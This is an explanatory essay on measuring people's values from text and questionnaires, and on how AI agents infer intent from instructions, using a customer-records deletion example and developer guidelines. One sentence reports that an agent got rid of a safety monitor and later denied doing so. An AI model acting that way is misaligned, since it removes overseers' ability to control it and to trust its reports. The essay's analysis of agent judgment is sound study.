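When participants compared two unlabelled charts, one based on their own answers and one on the model's, 15 of the 20 preferred their own. Some of the five who chose the model's chart blamed the questionnaire. One had misread several questions, and another said Koreans like her tend to choose answers in the middle of the scale.

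### One person, several audiences

People write differently to a boss than to a friend. For *Value Faces* (2026), Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh collected 79 chat logs from 18 people, mostly students, each log covering one relationship or group. Gemma 3 27B, a Google model from 2025, rated how strongly the person expressed each of the ten basic values in each conversation. Using only these ratings, a program matched a new conversation to the right relationship 36.8 per cent of the time, compared with 23.0 per cent by chance.

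The participants recognised many of the differences the model found. Before seeing any results, they answered questions such as whether they showed more achievement toward one person than another. When they chose one of the two, their choice matched the model's 71.2 per cent of the time. The questions covered the largest differences for each participant, so agreement on smaller ones would probably be lower.

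One student had uploaded chats from two group projects, one that he led and one in which he was an ordinary member. His messages expressed more power and less benevolence in the project he led. He attributed this to his role, since leading meant telling others what to do. Another participant said he valued achievement much more than his chats suggested.

Koo and colleagues argue that researchers should not automatically treat what people express as a flawed measure of an underlying trait, because each relationship calls for different values. Collecting more text may therefore not solve the problem. A thousand more messages to the same colleague would show more precisely how someone behaves with that colleague, but might show nothing about how the person ranks work against family. The study doesn't show that the values people hold change from one conversation to the next. The student could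 have cared equally about helping others in both projects and had fewer occasions to say so in one of them.

### How unreliability weakens a correlation

Even if text and questionnaire measured exactly the same thing, their scores would not agree perfectly, because both contain random error. Reliability can be read as the share of the differences between people's scores that is not random. The expected correlation is:

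observed r = true r × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

If the true correlation is 0.6 and the reliabilities are 0.5 and 0.7:

0.6 × √(0.5 × 0.7) ≈ 0.35

Psychologists call this attenuation. A researcher who saw only the 0.35 might conclude that the two measures had little in common, although much of the gap comes from random error.

Running the formula backwards gives an estimate of the true correlation, but the answer depends on which reliability one uses. For the Schwartz Value Survey, published averages across the ten basic values range from about 0.61 to 0.68. The calculations below use the lower figure, which allows for more random error. For the word list, Ponizovskiy and colleagues report an average internal consistency of 0.94, which means that different words for the same value tend to appear in the same texts. They also compared what 1,235 bloggers wrote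 in two successive years. After a correction for how much each person wrote about values in general, scores from the two years correlated at only 0.32 on average, ranging from 0.16 for power to 0.63 for tradition. Taking 0.13 as a typical result for Facebook, the word list's two figures give:

0.13 ÷ √(0.61 × 0.94) ≈ 0.17

0.13 ÷ √(0.61 × 0.32) ≈ 0.29

The second estimate is more relevant to held values, which should last longer than one batch of posts. It is rough, because the 0.32 comes from blogs rather than Facebook and counts any real change in the bloggers' values as error. Still, both estimates are low. Random error alone could reduce a perfect correlation to 0.13 only if the word list's reliability were about 0.03, which would make its scores almost pure noise. Random error therefore explains only part of the poor match between text and survey.

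The formula covers only random error. Someone who always plays down their ambition in public makes a consistent error, which lowers the correlation with what they privately want but leaves reliability high. Errors can also raise a correlation if both measures share them. A person who wants to seem generous may write generous posts and give generous questionnaire answers, so the two measures would match even though the person isn't generous.

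A low correlation shows that a text score can't stand in for a questionnaire score when someone needs to know about an individual. Correcting for attenuation doesn't change this, because it estimates how the underlying qualities are related and leaves each person's score as noisy as before. A low correlation doesn't show which of the two measures is at fault, but a result from Ye and colleagues suggests that the text scores may be part of the problem. Their method's scores for bloggers correlated with the word list's at only 0.04 to 0.09 for the four larger groups of values. Both methods used text, so the faults of questionnaires can't explain the disagreement.

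Ponizovskiy and colleagues argue that weak correlations can still be useful for comparing large groups, where random errors average out. The comparison works only if the groups express their values in the same way. In their data, women referred to universalism less often than men, although surveys find that women on average consider it more important. They suspect that discussions of broad social issues were less welcoming to women.

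### How good a standard is the questionnaire?

Questionnaires can mislead too, and the most common worry is that people give answers that make them look good. Psychologists measure this tendency with the Marlowe-Crowne scale, which asks about admirable but rare conduct, such as never being irritated when someone asks a favour. People who claim a lot of such conduct are presumably flattering themselves or trying to win approval.

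In *Value Priorities and Social Desirability* (1997), Schwartz and colleagues gave a social desirability scale and a value survey to 207 Israeli adults and 131 Finnish social work students. A link between the two measures could mean that people with high scores on the scale really care more about social harmony, or that they embellish their answers. If they care more about harmony, they should rate conformity, security, benevolence and tradition higher, and rate values that can disturb harmony, such as hedonism and power, lower. Both samples supported this first explanation and gave only weak evidence for the second. If the first explanation is right, statistically controlling for social desirability would also remove real differences in values. But both instruments were questionnaires, so the study could not rule out that some people sincerely reported a flattering picture of themselves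 in both.

Text has the same problem, often to a greater degree. A researcher's questionnaire is usually confidential, while a person's friends, relatives and employer may all read their Facebook posts. Zhu and colleagues hope that posts will expose a selfish person who denies being selfish on a questionnaire, but this assumes that people are more guarded with researchers than with the people they know.

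People also use rating scales differently. Suppose Ana gives tradition a 5 and her average rating for all the items is 5.2, while Ben gives it a 4 and his average is 3.4. Ana's rating is higher, but tradition is less important to her than most other values and more important to Ben. The usual correction subtracts each person's average:

Ana: 5 − 5.2 = −0.2

Ben: 4 − 3.4 = 0.6

This fits Schwartz's theory, in which a value matters relative to other values. But if Ana really does care more than Ben about everything, the correction erases the difference. It also doesn't help with someone who gives every item a 3 or a 4, since all their corrected scores will be close to zero. And because one person's corrected scores must add up to about zero, a high score on one value forces others down. Ten unrelated values would have an average correlation of about −0.11 (−1/9) after the correction, so some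 of the apparent conflict between values comes from the arithmetic.

Other evidence is more favourable to questionnaires. Koo and colleagues cite research that finds people's answers relatively stable over time, as one would expect if they reflect lasting priorities. The close match between people's answers and descriptions by their friends or partners is stronger evidence, because friends and partners have seen how the person behaves. But they may also have heard the person describe themselves many times, so their descriptions may not be fully independent of the person's own answers.

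### Values and behaviour

If values guide people's choices, a good measure of values should be related to what people do. Bardi and Schwartz tested this in 2003 by comparing people's values with their everyday behaviour, as rated by themselves and by their partners or peers. Stimulation and tradition were strongly related to the behaviour that expresses them. Hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction were moderately related to it, and security, conformity, achievement and benevolence only weakly.

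Bardi and Schwartz think social norms explain much of the difference. Almost everyone helps a friend move house, including people who rank benevolence low, so helping is weak evidence of how much someone values benevolence. A questionnaire can therefore measure values accurately even if its scores relate only weakly to behaviour. Actions also usually serve one value at the expense of another. In *Value Priorities and Behavior*, Schwartz writes that earlier researchers mostly either picked a few values that seemed relevant to a behaviour or correlated a whole list of values with it. Neither approach directly measures how people choose between two conflicting values.

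People's questionnaire scores for power were moderately related to their behaviour but unrelated to how often they used words for power in essays or on Facebook. The questionnaire seems to detect something that people leave out of their writing, which suggests that the word counts are the inaccurate measure for power. For security and conformity, the questionnaire scores were only weakly related to behaviour as well, so either the questionnaire or the word counts could be wrong.

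Later meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, have found that value scores are related to personality and moral concerns in the directions theory predicts, but they mostly compare one questionnaire with another. Boyd and colleagues object that such studies explore different parts of how people see themselves and may never capture how they behave. Ponizovskiy and colleagues agree that little research has yet linked values to direct records of behaviour.

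### Why arguments are a special case

Most value detectors were trained on arguments or political texts, which are particularly weak evidence of what an author cares about. A skilled writer who wants to persuade chooses reasons that will appeal to the audience. In 2015, Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer showed that American conservatives found arguments for a liberal policy more persuasive when the arguments appealed to values that conservatives tend to hold, and that liberals responded in the same way to arguments for conservative policies. This technique is called moral reframing. A detector that correctly labelled a reframed argument would identify the values of its intended readers.

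Feinberg and Willer also found that participants asked to persuade someone from the other political side mainly argued from their own side's values. An amateur's argument may therefore be better evidence of its author's values than a professional's. Lobbyists, lawyers and campaign staff know how to argue from other people's values, and they write a large share of the policy arguments that a detector might be asked to label.

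Many of them are also paid to take a side. A lawyer may appeal to property rights when hired by a landlord and to the protection of vulnerable people when hired by a tenant. Party manifestos add a complication because many people write them together. Ponizovskiy and colleagues compared Republican and Democratic manifestos from 1960 to 2016 and found that the Republican ones contained more words for self-direction, even though surveys associate that value, if anything, with the political left. They suggest that in the United States individual freedom is a tradition that the party wants to preserve. A Republican who defends gun ownership in the name of liberty might then be motivated by respect for tradition.

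Even sincere authors can be wrong about their own reasons. In an experiment that Nisbett and Wilson reported in 1977, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason. People can justify an opinion they already hold in the same way, by finding a respectable value that supports it. A homeowner who dislikes a planned block of flats may sincerely talk about the character of the neighbourhood when their main worry is the price of their house. Questionnaires have this problem too, because they depend on people knowing what motivates them, but they at least don't ask people to defend a conclusion they have already reached.

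A single argument is therefore very poor evidence of its author's values, and a hundred arguments for the same client are not much better. A person's arguments would be better evidence if the person kept appealing to the same value before different audiences, especially where another appeal would have been more persuasive. Someone who talks to investors, voters and their own children about fairness probably cares about it.

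### Whether text can reveal what a questionnaire hides

The weak correlations can also be read in favour of text. Questionnaires may miss part of what matters to people, and a text score that matched them perfectly would miss it too. Boyd and colleagues support this view, concluding that people's own words predict behaviour better than the survey does. The survey scores were related to only 6 of the 27 themes in people's accounts of their week, while themes from the values essays were related to 14. The pattern was similar in the Facebook data.

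The comparison favoured text in several ways. The essays supplied 16 themes and the survey only ten values, so the essays had more chances to match something. The same people wrote both essays, usually in one session, and someone who likes to write about God in the first may well mention church in the second. In the Facebook study, the researchers extracted values and behaviour from the same posts. They removed words that appeared on both the value and behaviour lists, but a religious post could still contain "faith", which counted as a value, and "worship", which counted as behaviour. But Boyd and colleagues also gave the essay writers a questionnaire about their recent behaviour, and the answers agreed closely with the essays, so the essays probably did reflect what people had done that week.

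A fairer test would use some behaviour that neither the text nor the questionnaire describes, such as recorded donations to charity. Suppose benevolence scores from a questionnaire correlate at 0.30 with donations, and text scores correlate at 0.15 with the questionnaire. If the text is merely a poor copy of the questionnaire, its correlation with donations should be about:

0.30 × 0.15 = 0.045

In that case, adding the text scores to the questionnaire would not improve predictions. If the text scores instead correlate with donations at 0.25, they must contain something the questionnaire misses. The questionnaire alone would account for 9 per cent of the differences in donations, and the two together for about 13 per cent. The correlation between text and questionnaire is 0.15 in both cases, so more studies comparing only those two could not settle the argument.

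The behaviour should require people to give something up, so that it reflects a ranking of values rather than good manners. It should also come from a different setting than the text. Otherwise a model might predict donations because someone had written about a fundraising event. One participant in the study by Yun and colleagues shows why sacrifice matters. She had given caring for nature a 5, and the model gave it a 2. She saw some merit in the model's score, because she cared a lot but was not doing much about it. Both scores might be accurate if hers reflects how important she considers nature and the model's reflects how much she gives up for it. Schwartz's definition of a value includes both, and only a record of her choices when caring for nature was expensive or inconvenient would show how much they differ.

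## Acting on instructions: inferring values or asking about them

An AI system seldom has a record of what its user has given up for their values. Usually it has only a sentence or two of instructions. Instructions tend to be short and leave out the reasons, because someone who can give an order doesn't need to persuade, as someone making an argument does. Anthropic's researchers looked for values that users had stated in conversations with Claude and found none in more than half of the conversations.

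### One instruction, four motives

Suppose a manager asks an AI agent (a model that uses software to carry out tasks) to "clear out the old customer records before the audit." At least four motives would explain the instruction, and each would justify different actions.

| Motive | What the agent would do | What it would leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Permanently delete personal details, including copies in backups | Sales figures that identify nobody |
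| Obedience to rules | Look up how long the law requires each kind of record to be kept, and delete those past the limit | Anything still within the legal period |
| Reputation | Remove records that would embarrass the company | Old records that look respectable |
| Tidiness | Move inactive customers to an archive | All the data, which stays recoverable |

An agent that guesses the wrong motive could do real damage. Permanent deletion suits the first motive but may break the law if the second was the real one. Archiving the records would satisfy a manager who wanted to tidy up, but not one who wanted the company to stop holding private details. If the agent correctly infers that the motive is reputation, it has a reason to stop, because deleting embarrassing records just before an audit may be destroying evidence.

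Schwartz's refined values of face and conformity to rules fit two of the motives well. Privacy and tidiness have no value of their own on his list, so a detector that uses it would have to force them under another value or leave them out.

Now suppose the manager adds, "I'm worried about our customers' privacy." The agent now knows which value is behind the instruction, but it still doesn't know what to do. It finds 2,000 customers who have bought nothing for five years, and 150 of them have open refund claims. Deleting those 150 records would protect the customers' privacy but might make them lose their refunds. Naming privacy doesn't settle which concern matters more, or whether the agent may wipe the backups, hire a contractor or write to the customers. The agent could instead replace names with codes, which would preserve the company's statistics but leave some risk that somebody could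 identify the customers.

A value inventory would not fill these gaps. It might give useful background by showing that the manager generally ranks rules above status, but it has no item about refund claims.

### How developers tell models to read instructions

In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. OpenAI considers instructions ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value, but not the only one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, sums up the change as asking the model to grasp what people want instead of following their words literally.

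That could give a model a lot of room to guess, and much of the new guidance limits this. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the model should keep what a user has said separate from what it has concluded about the user, and it should not turn a single request into a lasting preference. A preference inferred from context may never override an explicit instruction from the same person or someone with more authority. If the matter is unclear or sensitive, or the action is expensive, the model should state its assumption or ask. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent pays bills automatically but checks with the user when a payee's bank details have changed.

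In the customer records case, these rules would keep the agent from concluding that the manager always prefers deletion just because the manager had an old mailing list permanently deleted last month. If the company's instructions require keeping records for seven years, the agent could not override them based on a theory about the manager's concern for privacy.

A similar limit applies to guessing at opinions. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a user can ask for an answer that takes a particular side, but the model should not infer that wish from what it thinks the user would like to hear. A detector that had labelled a user "tradition" could lead the model to make that inference.

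OpenAI also considers what a model should do when it predicts that someone would change their mind on reflection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes OpenAI's warning that a model which "privately decides" what someone really wants replaces that person's judgment with its own. For example, if a user may regret sending an angry email, the model can point this out and help the user think it over, but it should not treat its prediction as a decision the user has already made. This seems the right rule for inferred values too, so an agent that suspects the manager would, on reflection, put the refunds first should mention them rather than silently settle the matter.

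Mowshowitz welcomes the guidance but complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases. The bill payments are an easy case because a sudden change of bank details is a familiar sign of fraud, and almost anyone would check. Few people would be as sure whether to interrupt a manager over some old records.

The previous version of the Spec is more useful on what an agent needs to know. One risk it lists is that a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files (OpenAI, 2025). To avoid such misunderstandings, it required the assistant and the user to share a "scope of autonomy" that settles which smaller goals the assistant may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when the assistant must stop for approval. The label "privacy" left much the same questions open. A scope for the customer records might allow the agent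 to delete personal details older than seven years, forbid it to touch open claims, and require it to show a list before deleting anything. An agent could follow that scope without knowing the manager's reasons for it.

The 2025 version also contains a similar example, in which a user asks the assistant to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails. In OpenAI's preferred response, the assistant shows the user the list of newsletters before unsubscribing and suggests archiving the emails so that the user can recover them. Although the user had explicitly asked for deletion, OpenAI thought the assistant should offer a reversible alternative because the user would bear the consequences of a mistake. Mowshowitz notes that in 2026 OpenAI moved the principle on controlling side effects down to a level that users can explicitly override.

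*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to act, gives broadly similar guidance. It says Claude should interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, and should attend to underlying goals and unstated standards. Because stopping to wait for a person can waste a lot of time on long tasks, Anthropic wants Claude to look for ways to ask without halting, or to make choices that people can see and reverse. It also wants Claude to be especially cautious about destructive actions, and says a pause is most likely to be worth the delay just before one.

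Under the constitution, a model may also have more than one overseer. Anthropic calls these overseers principals, and distinguishes between itself, the operators who build products on its models, and the users of those products. So the person who writes "clear out the old records" may not be the one whose values should determine what happens to those records.

Both developers treat an inferred value as one piece of evidence about what to do, weaker than an explicit instruction, and neither has its models work from a fixed list of human values such as Schwartz's. Both documents describe intended behavior, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Actual behavior can differ widely from what is intended. Constantin recalls that OpenAI reported, only a week before the revision, that an agent had got rid of a safety monitor and later denied doing so.

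### Whether models can work out what users leave unsaid

Experiments on unstated wishes usually concern preferences, which are narrower than values. Someone might prefer direct flights because they dislike wasting time, have a health problem or fear missing a connection, and a travel agent can book the right ticket without knowing the reason.

*UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested models as travel agents. Other language models played the customers, who revealed their preferences gradually and often indirectly. The agent could ask questions and search for flights, hotels and other bookings. The models were often competent at searching but much worse at finding out what the customers wanted. On average, their final choices satisfied all of a customer's preferences only 20 per cent of the time, and even the best models uncovered fewer than 30 per cent of the preferences by asking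 about them.

Part of the trouble is that models commit to an answer too early. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions for six kinds of task, such as writing code, into pieces that a simulated user supplied one at a time. Performance was on average 39 per cent lower than when models received everything at once. The models often filled the gaps with assumptions, gave a full answer before they had enough information, and then relied on that answer when later messages contradicted it. An agent that deleted the records before learning about the refunds would be making the same mistake, with worse consequences.

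Models can also fail to follow preferences they have been given. Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*, wrote 3,000 pairs of a user preference and a later question it was relevant to. When ten turns of unrelated conversation separated the two, most of the models they tested followed the preference in fewer than 10 per cent of cases unless they received extra help, such as a reminder. This measures attention to earlier text more than insight into people, but a model that ignores stated preferences is unlikely to act on values it has inferred.

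All three experiments tested models that newer ones have replaced, and current agents may do considerably better. The design of the tests is a more lasting limitation. A simulated customer has a written list of preferences, which makes scoring easy, whereas real people discover some of their preferences only when they see the options. None of the three used a value inventory. Yun and colleagues compared a model's conclusions with people's questionnaire answers, but their model didn't carry out instructions. These studies therefore don't show whether inferring a person's values helps an agent do what that person wants.

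A test of that would need participants to fill in a values inventory, give an agent ambiguous instructions about their own affairs, and then judge several possible results without knowing how the agent had chosen them. If they rated results based on inferred values no higher than results based on the instruction and common sense, the value labels would not have improved the agent's choices.

### Separating goals from mistakes

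Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that even unlimited observation of people's behaviour would not be enough to infer what they care about, because behaviour depends on both their goals and their errors, and nobody can observe either one separately. If they are right, an agent that had watched the manager deal with records for ten years still could not tell from observation alone what the manager cared about.

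Suppose the manager has never deleted a record. The manager may value a complete history and act on that value sensibly, or may value customers' privacy but keep forgetting to delete anything. A third, absurd possibility is that the manager wants above all to delete records but always does the opposite of what would achieve it. All three descriptions predict the same behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann express the problem with two unknowns. A reward function R gives a number to each action in each situation, and represents what the person wants. A planner p turns that reward function into behaviour, and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The behaviour itself, called a policy and written π, is the result:

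p(R) = π

The observer is assumed to know π, exactly what the person would do in every situation, and wants to infer R, the person's reward function. Even with this knowledge, the observer can't rule out any R, because for every reward function there is some planner that converts it into the observed behaviour. For example, a planner could ignore the reward and always produce π.

Scientists often face several theories that fit the same data, and they generally prefer the simplest. Most of the paper is about why simplicity doesn't help here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure it by the length of the shortest computer program that could produce a description of the planner and the reward function. Three implausible accounts turn out to be among the simplest:

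- The person wants nothing, and just behaves this way.
- The person is perfectly rational, and wants to do exactly what they do at each moment.
- The person is perfectly irrational, and wants to avoid exactly what they do at each moment.

Any account that fits a person's behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce it. These three accounts need little more than that. A realistic account has to include much more, such as how strongly each bias affects the person. Armstrong and Mindermann mention experiments on anchoring, in which an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for something. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full description of a person's planner would have to include such details.

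Nor can simplicity rule out the opposite of the truth. Define a reversed planner, −p, that treats every reward function as if its signs were switched, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then give it the reversed goals:

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

The reversed person wants the opposite of what the real one wants and plans in the opposite way, and so does the same things. Describing this person takes hardly any more code than describing the real one, since the only addition is an instruction to reverse both the goals and the planning. An AI system that adopted the reversed goals would predict the person's behavior perfectly, but when it acted for them, it would do as badly as it could by their real goals.

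Without an assumption about how rational the person is, anything an AI system does could be at least half as bad as the worst thing it could do, depending on the person's goals.

### Replies to Armstrong and Mindermann

Critics have questioned whether simplicity is so unhelpful. Human behaviour comes from brains, and if brains contain something like goals and biases, the shortest program that reproduces the behaviour may have to represent them too. The implausible accounts would then lose their advantage. This is a reasonable objection to the claim that realistic accounts must be more complex, but it doesn't address the reversed account, which would still be about as simple as the true one.

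Another objection is that the same argument would apply to physics, which has succeeded anyway. Physicists explain events by combining laws of nature with starting conditions, and one could invent degenerate combinations of those too. Defenders can accept the comparison and conclude that simplicity alone was never enough in physics either. Some critics doubt that people have a single reward function, in which case it is a mistake to search for the correct one. That would weaken the formal result, but it wouldn't make it any easier for a system to work out what somebody wants.

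Armstrong and Mindermann themselves offer a more constructive reply. People judge one another's goals and mistakes all the time, and their judgments often agree. Since the same theorem applies to people, they must share assumptions they didn't get from observing behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions because they concern which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. An AI system that started with a few good ones might be able to learn the rest from data.

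Language is an obvious candidate. The manager can say, "I keep meaning to delete those and never get round to it," which would distinguish forgetfulness from a love of complete records. Strictly speaking, the theorem still applies, because speaking is also behaviour, and the perfectly irrational manager would say the same thing. But the only extra assumption needed is that people usually mean roughly what they say. Almost everyone would accept this, although the previous section's evidence on persuasion and self-presentation shows that it has exceptions.

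Language models also learn from text in which people constantly describe one another's aims and errors. A model trained on enough of it would judge the reversed manager as ridiculous as a person would. But such text can't provide a reason to trust the judgments in it, so developers who rely on them are making a normative assumption on their users' behalf. OpenAI explicitly made such an assumption in 2025, when it told its models to assume that users have goals and preferences similar to those of "an average, reasonable human being". This will serve most users well most of the time, but it will fail with an overseer who has unusual priorities.

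Shared assumptions also have limits. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations for the same behaviour. They also cite research in which people disagreed about the rational choice in a gambling puzzle, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

The theorem therefore rules out only inference from behaviour without assumptions, which nobody uses in practice. When an agent reads an instruction, part of anything it concludes about the overseer comes from its own assumptions and would have been much the same whoever had written the instruction. The overseer can correct those assumptions only after finding out what they are.

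### The case for asking

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) proposes a method that relies on interviews. It treats a value as the set of things a person pays attention to when making a choice they find meaningful. On this view, the word "privacy" is too vague to guide anyone. A fuller statement of the manager's value might mention details that customers would be surprised to learn the company still has, and cases where a customer would suffer if the company forgot them. The second item would alert an agent to the refund claims.

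The method has three main stages:

1. A chatbot interviews each participant about how an AI system should respond to a difficult message, such as a request for advice about an abortion. It asks about the reasons behind the person's first answer and summarises what they would pay attention to on a "values card", which the participant can correct.
2. Participants read short stories about someone who moves from acting on one card to acting on another, and say whether that person has become wiser.
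3. A program combines these answers into a "moral graph", in which the cards are points and an arrow leads from one card to another that participants considered wiser in that kind of situation.

Unlike value labels, the arrows rank values within a particular context. A participant can judge that respecting a young person's independence is wiser than strictness in one situation without claiming that it always comes first.

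The researchers tried the method on a representative sample of 500 Americans, using three deliberately divisive messages. Of the participants, 89.1 per cent felt well represented by the process, and 89 per cent thought the final graph was fair even if their own value was not voted the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about an abortion, often rose to the top, although these people had no extra votes.

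These results are impressive for such contentious subjects, but they are participants' ratings of the procedure, and a participant can feel well represented by an eloquent card that a chatbot largely wrote. Checking whether a second interview produced the same cards, and whether the cards predicted the participant's choices, would be a stronger test. The method also aims to find values that a whole population can accept, so an agent with one overseer could use the interview but would have little use for the graph.

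Ordinary clarifying questions are less ambitious and easier to test. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had GPT-4 question people about which articles to recommend, when it is acceptable to steal food, and what a valid email address looks like. GPT-4 often predicted people's later decisions better from their answers than from instructions that similar participants had written unaided. Participants reported that answering questions took less effort than writing a prompt, and that the questions raised points they had not thought of.

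Models can learn to ask better questions. In *STaR-GATE*, Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Mistral 7B, on conversations with simulated users who had detailed backgrounds. The training rewarded questions that made the model more likely to produce the answer a stronger model had written with full knowledge of the user. After two rounds, a judge model preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 72 per cent of tasks.

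Asking questions helps agents as well. In *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave coding agents descriptions of real software faults with important details removed. Agents that could question a simulated user did up to 74 per cent better than agents that could not. But the models had difficulty telling incomplete descriptions from complete ones, so they didn't reliably ask when they needed to. This is a serious weakness, since an agent that finds only one meaning in "clear out the old records" won't ask what the user meant.

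### What questions cost

Every question takes up someone's time, and the people who delegate the most often have the least time to spare. Asking too many questions also makes the answers worse. OpenAI warned in 2025 that an assistant that asks users to confirm trivial actions could train them to approve everything automatically. After approving twenty pointless requests, the manager may also approve the one that deletes the refund claims.

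Questions can also shape the answers. Armstrong and Mindermann mention evidence that people assess their own values differently depending on question order. In the study by Yun and colleagues, a participant began to agree with a model's mistaken account of him after reading its reasoning. If the agent asks, "Shall I delete these to protect customers' privacy?", a manager who was thinking about tidiness may well agree, since it would be awkward to say no. The agent would then record privacy as the manager's concern, even though the agent had suggested it.

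Questions about actions carry less of this risk than questions about values. For example, the agent could ask the manager, "Some of these customers have open refund claims. Should I delete their records, keep them, or leave them until the claims are settled?" This gives the manager useful information and a choice between real alternatives, without flattery. It also concerns a case where the four motives would lead to different actions. If every plausible motive called for the same action, the agent would not need to know which one was true.

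### When asking is worth the cost

A simple calculation shows how confident an agent should be before it acts without asking. Suppose that a right guess gains 1 point, a wrong guess loses 10, and asking costs 0.2 but always reveals the right answer. If the agent is right with probability p, acting straight away is worth on average:

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 10 = 11p − 10

Asking first is worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Acting is better only when 11p − 10 is more than 0.8, so p must be above 10.8/11, or about 98.2 per cent. An agent that is 95 per cent sure would gain 0.45 on average by acting and 0.8 by asking.

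With any other numbers, the required confidence is:

1 − cost of asking ÷ (gain if right + loss if wrong)

| Loss from a wrong guess | Confidence needed if asking costs 0.2 | If asking costs 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98.2% | 99.5% |
| 2 | 93.3% | 98.3% |
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 96.7% |
| 0 | 80.0% | 95.0% |

When errors do little harm, the agent can guess much more often. In the last row, a wrong guess merely fails to help, as when an assistant drafts a letter in the wrong tone and the user asks for another. Asking about the tone first would waste time if the assistant was already 85 per cent sure.

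The best model in the Russian study of value labels put the right value first for 85.9 per cent of unusually clear texts. If an agent guessed what to do with the same accuracy, acting without asking would lose an average of 0.55 points when the penalty for an error is 10 points, and gain 0.86 when there is no penalty. The agent's actual accuracy on instructions could be higher, because a wrong label sometimes leads to the right action, or lower, because a right label often leaves several actions open.

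The calculation is valid only if the agent accurately estimates how likely it is to be right. If its confidence is 99 per cent in cases where it is right only 90 per cent of the time, it will act when it should ask, and lose 0.1 points on average instead of gaining 0.8. A developer using such a rule would have to compare the agent's confidence with how often it correctly infers what users want, for each kind of task.

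Small chances of error also add up over a long task. An agent that makes 20 independent assumptions, each with a 98 per cent chance of being right, has only about a 67 per cent chance of getting them all right. Listing the riskiest assumptions in one message burdens the user far less than interrupting them 20 times.

Asking is worth less if people answer carelessly. If the manager's answer leads to the right action 95 per cent of the time, asking is worth 0.95 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.25. At 90 per cent it is worth −0.3, so the agent would do better to leave the records alone. Trivial questions waste the overseer's attention and so make the agent's important questions less valuable too.

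Sometimes the agent can avoid choosing between guessing and asking by making its first step reversible. It could move the inactive customers' records to a locked archive, where they could still be deleted later, and send the manager one question about the open refund claims. This would nearly finish the work if the manager wanted to tidy up, and would delay it by a few hours if the motive was privacy or the law, provided the manager replies before the audit.
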